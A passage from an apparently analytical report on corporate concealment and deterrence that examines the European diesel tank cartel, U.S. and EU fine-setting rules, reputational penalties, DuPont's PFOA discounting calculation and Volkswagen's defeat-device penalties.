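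The remaining reason is that, if inspectors choose whom to inspect by comparing companies, a small tank doesn't look suspicious when rivals' tanks are small too. The average tank held about 16 litres, but the researchers calculate that cars needed nearly 30 to comply on the road. In the basic condition, spreading the blame lowers S, while rivals' silence and similar tanks lower p.

The researchers briefly mention the counterargument that when everyone is violating the rules, one investigation can expose them all. Any of the three companies could also betray the others, and one eventually did.

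### What the companies expected to pay

To quantify the model, Alé-Chilet and colleagues used car registrations in seven countries from 2007 to 2018 to estimate what European buyers would pay for each feature of a car and what each car cost to make. They then simulated profits with larger tanks. The result depends on what the companies would have done without an agreement, which nobody can observe. If the whole industry would have complied, acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €345 million, including €153 million for Volkswagen. If the three companies would only have matched the somewhat larger tanks of other manufacturers, the reduction was at least €69 million.

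The agreement reduced other manufacturers' profits by between €66 million and €109 million, depending on the scenario, because they had to compete with more attractive diesels from the three companies. But once the three had fitted undersized tanks, the other manufacturers together earned €327 million more by doing the same than the total of what each would have earned as the only one to comply. Violations can therefore spread across an industry even if only a few companies conspire.

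The researchers also compared the companies' gains with a penalty that would have made harmful collusion unprofitable. This penalty equals the net loss to everyone outside the group, mostly damage to health from the extra pollution. In the milder scenario, the penalty is €1.77 billion and the group gained €200 million, or 11 percent of that amount. In the more serious scenario, the penalty is €5.98 billion and the group gained €410 million, or 7 percent. Because the companies went ahead, they cannot have expected to pay more than they gained. If the law had imposed the full penalty, a slightly more than 11 percent chance of having to pay it would have deterred them in either scenario.

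All of these figures assume that the companies weighed profits against penalties as the model describes. They also assume that the cars broke the emissions rule, which the antitrust case did not establish. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the EU's competition department, describes the conduct as restricting competition over cleaning "beyond regulatory requirements". BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were always well above the sizes the working groups had agreed. The Commission accepted that actual tanks were much larger than the 8 to 10 litres under discussion.

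But a tank larger than 10 litres can still be too small. In independent road tests of 84 diesel models with the urea system, emissions averaged three times the limit, and 74 percent of the models exceeded it. The cars had passed the official laboratory test, so whether these results count as violations depends on where compliance is judged. Alé-Chilet and colleagues judge it on the road, in keeping with the purpose of the rule, and note that the Commission's antitrust officials had no authority to decide the question.

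### The fine and how the case came to light

The Commission fined the cartel €875 million. The working paper puts the fine at €2.7 billion and states that this was enough to make good the harm. The official summary of the decision, the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), lists fines of €502.4 million for Volkswagen, €372.8 million for BMW and nothing for Daimler. All three received a 20 percent reduction because the Commission had never before punished a cartel of this kind, and 10 percent for settling. Volkswagen got a further 45 percent off for cooperating. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. Reversing the reductions gives a total between €2.7 billion and €2.9 billion, depending on how they combine, so the working paper's €2.7 billion is evidently what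 the companies would have owed before any discount.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues put the net loss to society at between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. The €875 million antitrust fine was less than even the lower figure, but it was two to four times what the group gained. Counting that fine alone, the break-even probability of detection was 23 percent in the milder scenario and 47 percent in the other, so a one-in-three chance of detection would have deterred the group only in the milder scenario. The companies probably put the odds much lower. They kept records of their meetings, which Alé-Chilet and colleagues take as a sign that they expected no antitrust case at all.

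According to the Commission, Daimler reported the contacts on December 9, 2015, less than three months after Volkswagen's test-cheating software became public and nearly two years before the Commission inspected the companies' premises in October 2017. Volkswagen followed in July 2016. A participant therefore exposed the cartel before inspectors did, and the agreement that had kept the companies quiet about one another stopped protecting them once one of them expected discovery. The working paper also states, contrary to these dates, that Daimler came forward only after the inspections.

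Regulators can also make detection depend less on what rivals do by measuring each product against a fixed limit under realistic conditions. From 2017 the EU replaced its laboratory procedure with more demanding tests, which later included driving on the road. Among cars approved under the new procedure, the three companies raised the average dose of fluid from 1.6 to about 1.8 percent of fuel consumption, and average emissions fell from 2.8 to roughly 1.5 times the limit. The Volkswagen scandal had made all three more cautious by then, so the new tests account for only part of the improvement.

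## How fines are set and what else a firm loses

If companies expect regulators to catch one concealment in three, a penalty must exceed three times the gain to deter them. Legislators rarely write penalties that way. Most statutes use a fixed cap for each violation, a sum for each unit sold, a share of turnover, or a multiple of the gain or loss.

A fixed cap on fines is easy to apply, but it does not depend on how much the firm gained. The general fines statute in the U.S. Code (2011) sets a standard maximum of $500,000 for an organisation convicted of a felony. Cruise's criminal fine was that amount. A company that gained $10 million by hiding a defect would keep $9.5 million after paying that fine, even if detection were certain. Recent American laws on frontier AI also cap penalties, but they do so per violation, so the total can still be large if prosecutors can charge many violations.

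When the law treats each product as a separate violation, as the US Clean Air Act can for cars, the cap applies per unit, so the maximum penalty grows with sales, as the gain does. A carmaker that saves $300 on each car and risks a $3,000 penalty for each breaks even when the chance of being penalized is 10 percent, whether it sells a thousand cars or a million.

European competition law limits fines to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. Turnover is a better guide to what a company can pay than to what it gained. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most €1 billion, so its break-even probability is 5 percent if it gained €50 million and 60 percent if it gained €600 million. The limit is also low for a young company whose value lies mostly in expected future sales.

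A multiple of the gain avoids this mismatch, but someone has to measure the gain.

### The American formula for criminal fines

The Alternative Fines Act, which the Department of Justice (2024) quotes in its manual for tax prosecutors, lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the crime or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater. For a company, this limit replaces the $500,000 cap if it is higher than the cap. The court can ignore the limit based on gain or loss if calculating those amounts would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing.

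The Department of Justice also alerts prosecutors to *Apprendi v. New Jersey*, a 2000 Supreme Court ruling that requires a jury to find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. Prosecutors who want a large fine after a trial may therefore have to prove the size of the gain to a jury, and the company holds most of the evidence.

The Act sets only a maximum. Federal judges consult the U.S. Sentencing Commission's advisory *Guidelines Manual* (2025) to choose an amount. They start with a base fine, which is the greatest of three amounts: a figure from a table that ranks offences by seriousness, the company's gain, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The figures in the 2025 table run from $8,500 to $150 million.

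The judge then works out a culpability score. Every company starts with five points. A company with at least 5,000 employees gets five more if a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. Similar misconduct in the recent past adds one or two points, and obstructing the investigation adds three. An effective compliance programme can take off three points, and prompt self-reporting with full cooperation takes off five.

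The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier for the base fine. The judge picks a fine within the resulting range and adds any gain the company has not otherwise given up, for example by compensating victims. The total cannot exceed the statutory maximum.

Suppose a court convicts the invented company that gained $10 million by hiding a defect. The losses to others total no more than that, and the figure in the table is lower, so the base fine is $10 million and the statutory maximum is $20 million. The company has repaid nothing.

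| Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range ($ million) | With the gain added | After the statutory maximum | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.5 to 2 | 10.5 to 12 | 10.5 to 12 | 83 to 95% |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 or more | 2 to 4 | 20 to 40 | 30 to 50 | 20 | 50% |

Even with the highest culpability score, the fine deters this company only if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. The Guidelines base their multipliers on blame and not on the chance of escaping detection, which a deterrence multiplier would reflect. A company that hides a test result well enough to avoid investigation for ten years gets no extra culpability points for hiding it, because the obstruction points apply only to conduct during the investigation, prosecution or sentencing.

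Judges choosing a fine within the range should consider "adequate deterrence", among other factors, and could reasonably argue that a well-hidden offence needs a larger fine. But the Guidelines do not list the odds of detection as a factor, and the statutory maximum would still apply.

Deterrence is stronger when the company must also compensate victims. If it repaid the $10 million and paid the maximum fine of $20 million, it would lose $30 million, and the break-even probability would fall to 33 percent, about the detection rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for accounting fraud. The maximum fine can also be much larger when other people lose more than the company gains. With a provable loss of $40 million, the maximum fine is $80 million and the break-even probability is 12.5 percent. But the loss has to be financial, so an illness or a death counts only through the costs it causes.

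Many corporate crimes fall outside the formula. It does not cover environmental offences or obstruction of an investigation, the kind of offence Cruise admitted. For these, the judge sets the fine under general sentencing law. Courts used the formula for only 36 of the 110 organisations they sentenced in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Prosecutors also use the formula to calculate fines in settlements. In Boeing's case, the base fine was the $243.6 million the company had saved on pilot training, according to a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Base Fine*.

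### Settling by precedent

Most companies settle, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on negotiation. Columbia law professor John Coffee writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Volkswagen and the Culture of Silence* that a company's lawyers chart the penalties in similar cases from the past decade or more. They then argue that it would be unreasonable to demand several times as much from their client. Coffee thinks this works particularly well with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which usually stays close to its earlier penalties.

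The earlier penalties may have been too small to deter anyone. Coffee's main example is from 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines and trucks settled claims that they had fitted about 1.3 million vehicles with defeat devices, which cheated emissions tests much as Volkswagen's software later did. They paid a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then a record for an environmental case, or about $64 per vehicle. Ford paid $2.5 million over similar devices in some 60,000 vans, or about $42 each. Coffee argues that a company could reasonably conclude from these settlements that cheating would cost it little.

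Inflation makes the problem worse, because a penalty that matches an old one in dollars is smaller in real terms. The U.S. Sentencing Commission last adjusted the Guidelines table in 2015. By its own figures, a dollar in 2014 had the buying power of $1.36 in 2025, so the fines had lost about a quarter of their value. The Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) correct for this by raising the top figure from $150 million to $200 million, but only for offences committed on or after November 1, 2026.

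Coffee's account rests on knowledge of legal practice and a few striking cases, and some evidence counts against a strong version of it. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of the variation in penalties for environmental violations. If prosecutors followed precedent closely, the penalties should have been more predictable, although a statistical model can easily miss similarities between cases that lawyers would recognize. Prosecutors can also abandon precedent under strong enough political pressure. Coffee cites a count of more than $200 billion in fines on American banks between the 2008 financial crisis and October 2015.

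### Losing the trust of customers and investors

Fines are often a small part of what a company loses when its misconduct becomes public. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined all 585 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. Companies paid fines or civil settlements in only 231 of these cases, and legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company across the whole sample. But the companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value as the news came out.

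Part of this fall only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted their estimate of that correction and the legal penalties that investors expected. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning the future income a company loses because customers buy less and lenders and suppliers demand better terms. For a company worth $1 billion, the average loss of $380 million would consist of about $93 million for the correction, $33 million for legal penalties and $253 million for reputation. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties.

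The reputational loss is what remains after the subtraction, so it absorbs any error in the other two estimates. American cases also unfold over several years, so rumours and unrelated news can distort the share prices. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by studying Britain, where regulators at the time announced a case only once, after they had settled the penalty. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned the full legal cost when they learned of the misconduct. The reputational loss was still nearly nine times the fine. A larger American study of corporate lawsuits, which Armour and colleagues cite, found smaller losses, possibly because it included less serious cases.

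If the invented company's reputational loss were 7.5 times its $20 million fine, the total sanction would be $170 million, and the break-even probability would drop from 50 percent to about 6 percent. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to judge deterrence by legal penalties alone. They point out that they studied only companies that were caught, so they cannot tell whether the total sanction was high enough to deter the others.

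By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that violators' share prices fell by only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. A summary by the asset manager Mirova gives the figures for the 478 violations in the study. Legal penalties, including clean-up and compliance costs, averaged 2.26 percent of a company's market value, while its shares lost 0.62 percent. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, still far less than the average clean-up or compliance bill of $93.6 million.

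*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational loss in more recent data either. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent, but the British research by Armour and colleagues supports the finding. They found that all of the reputational loss came from misconduct that hurt customers or investors. When a company had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by failing to prevent money laundering, the announcement of the fine had no effect on its share price.

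The usual explanation is self-interest. An investor who has read false accounts will doubt later ones, and a customer who has bought a defective product will hesitate to buy again. Both can take their money elsewhere or insist on better terms. People downstream of a polluting factory usually buy nothing from it, and its customers still get the same product at the same price. In the European diesel case, buyers even got more luggage space because the fluid tanks were undersized.

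How much reputation adds to S therefore depends on whom the hidden fact endangers. A carmaker that conceals faulty brakes risks losing its customers, while one that conceals its emissions may lose little beyond the legal penalties. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that fines should be much greater when the victims are third parties. The Alternative Fines Act does not distinguish between third parties and customers. A business that needs a regulator's permission to operate can still lose more than a fine when it harms a third party. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permits in California although the victim was not a customer.

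### Who bears the cost

A company pays its fine with money that belongs to its shareholders. Under the Guidelines, a court can therefore reduce the fine of a company with few owners if people who each own at least 5 percent of it have already been fined for the same offence, so that they do not pay twice.

Shareholders in a large listed company usually had no part in the decision and may not notice the fine. Coffee notes that most shares in American public companies belong to diversified institutions with a small stake in each company, and that many of these institutions track an index. If a $1 billion fine takes 1 percent off the value of a $100 billion company, a pension fund with 0.5 percent of its money in that company loses 0.005 percent of its assets, or 50 cents for every $10,000 saved. The fund has little reason to spend time disciplining the managers. Volkswagen was an exception,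 because the Porsche family and the state of Lower Saxony held controlling stakes. In other companies, investors who bought after the violation may pay for profits that went to earlier shareholders.

Insurance can spread the cost further. Liability policies commonly cover damages and legal fees, but they often exclude fines, and courts in many jurisdictions refuse to enforce insurance against criminal penalties. If a company can insure part of S, concealment costs it less, unless the insurer raises the premium or inspects the company more closely.

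If a fine is large enough to damage the business, employees can lose jobs or pay, even those who knew nothing about the offence. Courts try to limit this. Under the Guidelines, a judge may reduce a fine that would threaten the company's survival. The exception is a company that operated mainly for a criminal purpose, whose fine should take all its net assets. A court is therefore likely to take less than everything a legitimate business owns, which lowers the wealth limit further.

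The managers who chose to conceal may lose very little. Coffee notes that a chief executive sometimes has to resign after a major scandal, but other senior executives generally keep their jobs. He proposes suspending stock options and bonuses for all of a company's managers for several years after a serious conviction, whoever was to blame. This would give each of them a financial reason to stop a colleague from breaking the law.

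## How delay shrinks a penalty: the DuPont calculation

The break-even probabilities so far compare a gain and a penalty as if both arrived on the same day. But a company that conceals a danger saves money at once and pays years later, if ever. In 1984 DuPont decided against cutting its PFOA emissions, and in 2017 it made its largest payment for the resulting harm.

From 1951 DuPont used PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew. By the end of the 1970s, it knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, did not break down in the environment and built up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit and monitored the babies of seven workers. It found the chemical in umbilical cord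 blood, and two of the seven had birth defects.

Federal law required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about evidence of a substantial risk. DuPont did not report the 1981 results and later argued that they were not conclusive enough to require reporting. The EPA learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing the company.

### The 1984 meeting

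DuPont managers met in Wilmington, Delaware, on May 22, 1984, to discuss what to do about the emissions. Schmid noted in *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984) that PFOA had just turned up in two public water systems near the plant, and that a planned expansion would raise air emissions from 16,000 to 25,200 pounds a year. An incinerator for the exhaust would cost about $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The managers agreed that the decision would depend on corporate image and liability. None of the options looked economically attractive to the Teflon business, although the cost was small for DuPont as a whole.

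DuPont did not install the incinerator, and it more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales conclude that it knowingly took a profitable risk, but the memo is not conclusive evidence of that. In it, Schmid recorded a consensus that low-level, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, and he expected DuPont to eliminate the emissions eventually by a cheaper method. The memo also contains no estimate of the odds of being caught. In a 2017 trial, DuPont said it had rejected incineration because burning PFOA might release another toxic chemical. According to Shapira and Zingales, company documents from the time of the decision listed cost as a reason and included plans to prevent such a release.

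### Discounting the sanctions

The gain in this calculation is the money DuPont saved by not installing the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales put it at $18.8 million in 1984 values.

To value the sanctions in the same way, they divide each payment by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual interest rate and t is the number of years from 1984 to the payment. They set r at 9.8 percent, the rate on three-month U.S. Treasury bills at the time. The table discounts the payments they list at that rate.

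| Year | Payment | Amount ($ million) | Divided by | Value in 1984 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | West Virginia fine | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 2001 | Settlement with the Tennants, a farming family | Undisclosed | 4.9 | Unknown |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | 107 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| 2005 | Commitment to fund a health study and medical monitoring | 350 | 7.1 | 49.1 |
| 2005 | EPA settlement for failing to report | 16.5 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
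| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | 670 | 21.9 | 30.6 |
| | Total | 1,144 | | 97 |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Dividing $18.8 million by that gives a break-even probability of 19 percent. If DuPont's managers thought the chance of being caught and punished was lower, the incinerator would have cost shareholders more than it saved them.

The article's introduction equates a $1 billion sanction in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984. The $100 million total is right mainly because of the 2005 payments, which make up two-thirds of it and were discounted over 12 fewer years. If DuPont had paid the whole $1.14 billion in 2017, the sanctions would have been worth $52 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 36 percent.

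Delay therefore raises the deterrence multiplier from 1/p to (1 + r)^t/p. With a one-in-three chance of detection, a 33-year delay at 9.8 percent a year raises it from 3 to 66.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution cost society at least $369 million in 1984 values, about 20 times the cost of the incinerator. They counted only treatment costs and deaths from six diseases that a scientific panel later linked to PFOA, among 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. They left out environmental damage. DuPont's sanctions came to about a quarter of the estimated cost to society. A single payment in 2017 would have had to be about $8.1 billion to match that cost.

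Giving up PFOA would have been far more expensive for DuPont than installing an incinerator. The managers thought stopping would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales estimate that this profit was worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, or 11 times the discounted sanctions, so continuing would have been more profitable even if punishment had been certain.

### Did the managers expect to be caught?

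Nobody knows what odds DuPont's managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that the odds must have been below 19 percent, partly because so many chemical companies failed to report risks. In February 1991, the EPA announced a one-time amnesty to encourage companies to search their files for studies they should have submitted (EPA 1991). Companies had complained that very high penalties discouraged such searches. Harford described this conflict between fines and honest reporting.

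The amnesty brought in 11,000 reports, four times as many as the EPA had received in the previous 15 years. If all of them were overdue, companies had submitted only about one in five reportable studies on time. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total since 1977 at more than 20,000, so the amnesty may account for about half of all reports. These figures measure reporting, not detection, and some companies probably sent in doubtful studies to be safe. But they suggest that much of the industry saw little risk in staying silent.

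Shapira and Zingales also point to four unlikely events that led to DuPont's punishment:

- The Tennants, whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill, found Bilott through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their records.
- DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that the company's servers kept them and that opponents could obtain them.
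- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Minnesota had no such rule, and a similar case against 3M stalled there.
- Bilott's team used $70 million from the class action to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews. About 65,000 people took part, and the resulting study made the 2017 settlement possible.

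A route to discovery that depends on four independent events, each with a 50 percent chance, will succeed only about 6 percent of the time, but there may have been other routes. For example, 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, after one of its employees had taken concerns to the regulator. Another lawyer or journalist could have followed that lead to DuPont. With four independent routes, each with a 6 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 23 percent, which is above the break-even point. The amnesty is better evidence because it does not depend on how DuPont's case turned out.

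### Testing the 19 percent

The break-even probability changes considerably with the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and recalculates the result.

| Assumption | Cost of abatement ($ million, 1984) | Sanctions ($ million, 1984) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 18.8 | 97 | 19% |
| The incinerator runs for 28 years | 14.9 | 97 | 15% |
| The interest rate is 13.5 percent | 11.8 | 43 | 27% |
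| The $350 million health commitment cost nothing | 18.8 | 48 | 39% |
| A quarter of the sanctions were unavoidable | 18.8 | 73 | 26% |
| DuPont pays another $1 billion in 2023 | 18.8 | 123 | 15% |
| Lost reputation equals the legal sanctions | 18.8 | 194 | 10% |

The published cost of $18.8 million is what DuPont would have spent if it had run the incinerator forever. The company used PFOA for only about 28 more years, so the lower figure is more realistic. On the other hand, a three-month interest rate is poorly suited to discounting payments decades away. The ten-year Treasury rate in May 1984 was 13.5 percent, and using it lowers the present value of distant sanctions and strengthens the case that polluting was profitable.

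The $350 million in the third change is the estimated value of a commitment, and DuPont may have spent much less. That estimate accounts for half the discounted total, so the result depends heavily on it.

The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont every later sanction. But the company was already liable for 32 years of emissions, and the incinerator would have treated exhaust from the plant's dryers, not the 16,000 pounds of PFOA that went into water each year. Shapira and Zingales noted in 2017 that an expensive new device might also have drawn attention to the earlier pollution. These considerations make abatement less attractive to the company and raise the break-even probability.

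Shapira and Zingales stop counting in 2017, although PFOA claims have continued. Later payments have little effect on the result because they are discounted back to 1984. An extra $1 billion in 2023 would have been worth only $26 million in 1984, and it would have taken nearly $8 billion to bring the break-even probability down to 6 percent. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that DuPont also tried to pass the cost on, claiming that Chemours, which it had spun off the year before, had to pay any damages in the 3,500 lawsuits. Chemours indicated that it might contest this.

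The published figure leaves out reputational loss. If DuPont's reputational loss had been 7.5 times its legal sanctions, the average for companies that falsified their accounts, the break-even probability would have been about 2 percent. But most of DuPont's victims were neighbours, not customers or investors, so its reputational loss was probably much smaller. And most of its 1984 directors had retired or died before the national press took up the story.

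Most of these changes leave the break-even probability at 10 percent or more. The conclusion that polluting paid is therefore fairly secure if the managers thought their chance of being punished was only a few percent, but doubtful if they thought it was near 20 percent. At one in three, the rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for accounting fraud, the expected sanction would have been $32 million and the incinerator would have been cheaper.

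### When the law stops counting

Delay can also reduce a fine before any discounting. In a 2005 memo explaining its settlement with DuPont, the EPA calculated a maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the 1981 results for nearly 20 years, at $25,000 a day until early 1997 and $27,500 a day after that. But a court might have applied a five-year time limit and counted only the most recent violations, which would have cut the maximum to $16.6 million. Under such a limit, hiding a fact for more than five years does not increase the fine.

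The amnesty also helped DuPont, which had taken part and claimed that the agreement waived penalties for failing to report contamination. The judge found the documents unclear, and the EPA agreed to limit the part of its claim about unreported contamination to the years 1992 to 1996. The EPA settled all eight alleged violations for $16.5 million, or $2.3 million in 1984 values. The settlement was the only federal penalty on the list for the nondisclosure itself.

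### Making delay less profitable

If DuPont had made every payment ten years earlier, the sanctions would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the break-even probability would have been 7.4 percent. If it had made them twenty years earlier, the figures would have been about $649 million and 2.9 percent. Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5 percent for the twenty-year case, but those figures do not follow from their interest rate.

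Part of the delay came before the outside world knew about the pollution. To shorten it, Shapira and Zingales recommend rewarding informants and having courts order companies to pay for research into the risks they create. DuPont had avoided such research. When its scientists proposed a study of exposed workers in 1991, the minutes recorded the answer "Do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales would also tax confidential settlements, because secrecy keeps other victims from learning that they have a claim.

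Another 16 years or so passed between the first disclosures and the 2017 settlement, as DuPont investigated internally, filed motions and appealed. To address this delay, Shapira and Zingales propose wider use of prejudgment interest, which a defendant pays for the time between the start of a claim and the final judgment. Suppose a company owes a victim $1 million in 2001, pays in 2017 and can earn 9.8 percent a year in the meantime. If interest compounds at that rate, the company owes $4.5 million and gains nothing by waiting. If the interest is simple, meaning it accrues only on the original sum, the company owes $2.6 million and saves more than 40 percent by waiting.

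Most American states cap prejudgment interest, and courts usually award simple rather than compound interest. Under the Ohio law that applied to DuPont, plaintiffs also had to show that the company had never seriously considered settling to receive it, which is nearly impossible. Shapira and Zingales would relax such conditions and have courts compound the interest at the company's borrowing rate, since victims who wait bear the risk that the company will run out of money. Even then, interest would run only from the start of the claim. Someone who developed cancer in 2005 might have no claim before that year, so the company would still benefit from the two-decade delay between its decision and the illness.

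## Volkswagen: expected gains against expected and actual costs

DuPont's 1984 memo doesn't estimate what the company might have to pay. There is more evidence about Volkswagen because investors sued it for disclosing its emissions cheating too late, and it argued in its defense that it had expected only a small fine. The break-even probability can therefore be calculated twice, first using the penalty Volkswagen says it expected and then using the bill it actually received.

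In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that it had put illegal software in about 585,000 diesel cars sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015. American regulators tested cars on rollers, following an exact sequence of speeds that they had published in advance. When the software did not detect that sequence, it cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

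In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, wearing out parts of the exhaust system. They made the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, which happens on the road but not on test rollers. Volkswagen added this check to older cars through a software update in 2014, which it described to regulators and customers as an improvement. A car with such a defeat device cannot get the certificate of conformity that every new model needs before sale in the United States.

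### What the cheating was worth

The simplest measure of Volkswagen's gain is the cost of the equipment it did not have to buy. Olaf Storbeck, a columnist at the financial commentary service Breakingviews, estimated this in September 2015, days after the scandal broke. Meeting the American limit probably required both of the main technologies for removing nitrogen oxides, as in BMW's American diesels, which would have added about €400 to the cost of each car. For the 482,000 American cars that regulators had identified by then, the saving was €193 million. If all 10.8 million cars with the software had needed the equipment, the saving would have been €4.3 billion, but that is a ceiling because European limits were looser.

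Fortune's *Volkswagen Could End Up Paying a Hefty Fine in Germany* (2016) reported that German prosecutors had set out to measure Volkswagen's gain from using software instead of expensive exhaust equipment, and that their spokesman warned it would be hard to determine. In 2018 they put the economic benefits at €995 million on 10.7 million cars, or about €93 a car, and ordered Volkswagen to give them up. Under a separate order over larger engines, its subsidiary Audi gave up roughly €795 million, according to Volkswagen (2018).

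The cost of the equipment Volkswagen avoided understates its gain from cheating if it could not have sold a compliant diesel. Volkswagen admitted in the plea agreement that its supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that met the new American limit and attracted enough buyers. Compliance was possible, since a BMW diesel did well in independent road tests published in 2014, but that was a large and expensive car. Volkswagen's likely alternative to cheating was to sell few diesels in America or none.

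The gain is then the profit on those sales. Storbeck put the operating profit on the affected cars worldwide at €12.1 billion, an average of €1,120 each. At that rate, Volkswagen earned €650 million on about 580,000 American cars. The true figure could be lower, because some buyers would have chosen a petrol Volkswagen instead, or higher, because operating profit deducts overheads that the company would have paid anyway. If Volkswagen had earned as much on every car as on the average Audi, €3,200, the total would be €1.9 billion.

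### What managers expected to pay

By August 2015 Volkswagen had asked the American law firm Kirkland & Ellis what a defeat device might cost it. According to ProPublica, the lawyers replied that the largest fine so far under the Clean Air Act was $100 million. Hyundai and Kia had paid that fine in 2014 over 1.1 million cars. Volkswagen calculated that this was about $91 a car in a March 2016 statement, reproduced in Automotive World's *Volkswagen considers shareholder lawsuit to be without merit*. It had expected a fine in the tens of millions or low hundreds of millions of dollars for some 500,000 cars. According to Volkswagen's *Key events*, part of its 2016 annual report, the total cost, including recalls, "appeared to be controllable" to the board members dealing with the matter.

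At $91 a car, the fine for 482,000 cars would have been $44 million, about a fifth of what Volkswagen had saved on equipment. Even a €200 million fine for 500,000 cars would only have offset the €400 saved on each car.

The Hyundai-Kia case was a poor guide for Volkswagen. The two companies had sold close to 1.2 million cars that emitted more greenhouse gases than they had certified (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*). They also gave up emissions credits worth around $200 million and had to spend $50 million to prevent further violations (Autoblog, 2014), which brought their full cost to about $320 a car. More importantly, they had picked their most favourable test results, but nobody accused them of lying to regulators, as Volkswagen had done for years. ProPublica infers from the Kirkland memo that the lawyers had not been told about Volkswagen's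 lies, though they did urge the company to check whether its statements to regulators had been "complete and not misleading".

Some people at Volkswagen may have expected a higher cost. The company gave its account while defending itself against investors, arguing that it had no duty to warn them because the expected cost was too small to affect the share price. In April 2014 employees briefed a supervisor on the possible fines per vehicle, which the plea agreement describes as substantial. In July 2015 the engineer Oliver Schmidt, who later went to prison in the United States, showed senior managers a slide that raised the possibility of an indictment, according to an FBI affidavit cited by ProPublica.

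Advice from 2015 also cannot explain a decision from 2006. The Hyundai-Kia settlement came eight years after that decision, and the nearest precedent at the time was the 1998 settlement over defeat devices in truck engines, at about $64 a vehicle. It is unclear whether the engineers knew of it. In November 2006 some of them objected to the software, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. He evidently thought discovery would be damaging, if only to himself. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, in the 2017 annual report, places the decision below board level. If that is right, the board's 2015 estimate is weak evidence of what the people who chose to cheat expected.

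### What Volkswagen actually paid

American authorities and customers obtained about $25 billion from Volkswagen over 580,000 cars, according to ProPublica, or about $43,100 a car. Much of this was for remedies rather than fines. Volkswagen set aside up to $10.033 billion to buy back or modify cars with the smaller engine and compensate their owners, according to NHTSA. It also committed $2.0 billion over ten years to charging stations and other support for zero-emission vehicles. The $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion civil penalty came to about $7,400 a car.

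Prosecutors calculated the criminal fine under the Sentencing Guidelines. They estimated the loss to customers and halved it to allow for the risk of losing in court, which gave a base fine of $8.5 billion. Volkswagen's culpability score was 11, partly because employees had destroyed documents, so the lowest fine in the range was twice the base, or $17.1 billion. Prosecutors reduced this by about 20 percent for cooperation, then subtracted $11 billion for the settlements with customers and a fund to offset the pollution.

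The base fine was about 33 times what Volkswagen saved on equipment for all its American diesels. It was so large because buyers had paid for "clean diesel" and could claim their money back, whereas DuPont's neighbours had to show that its chemical could make them ill.

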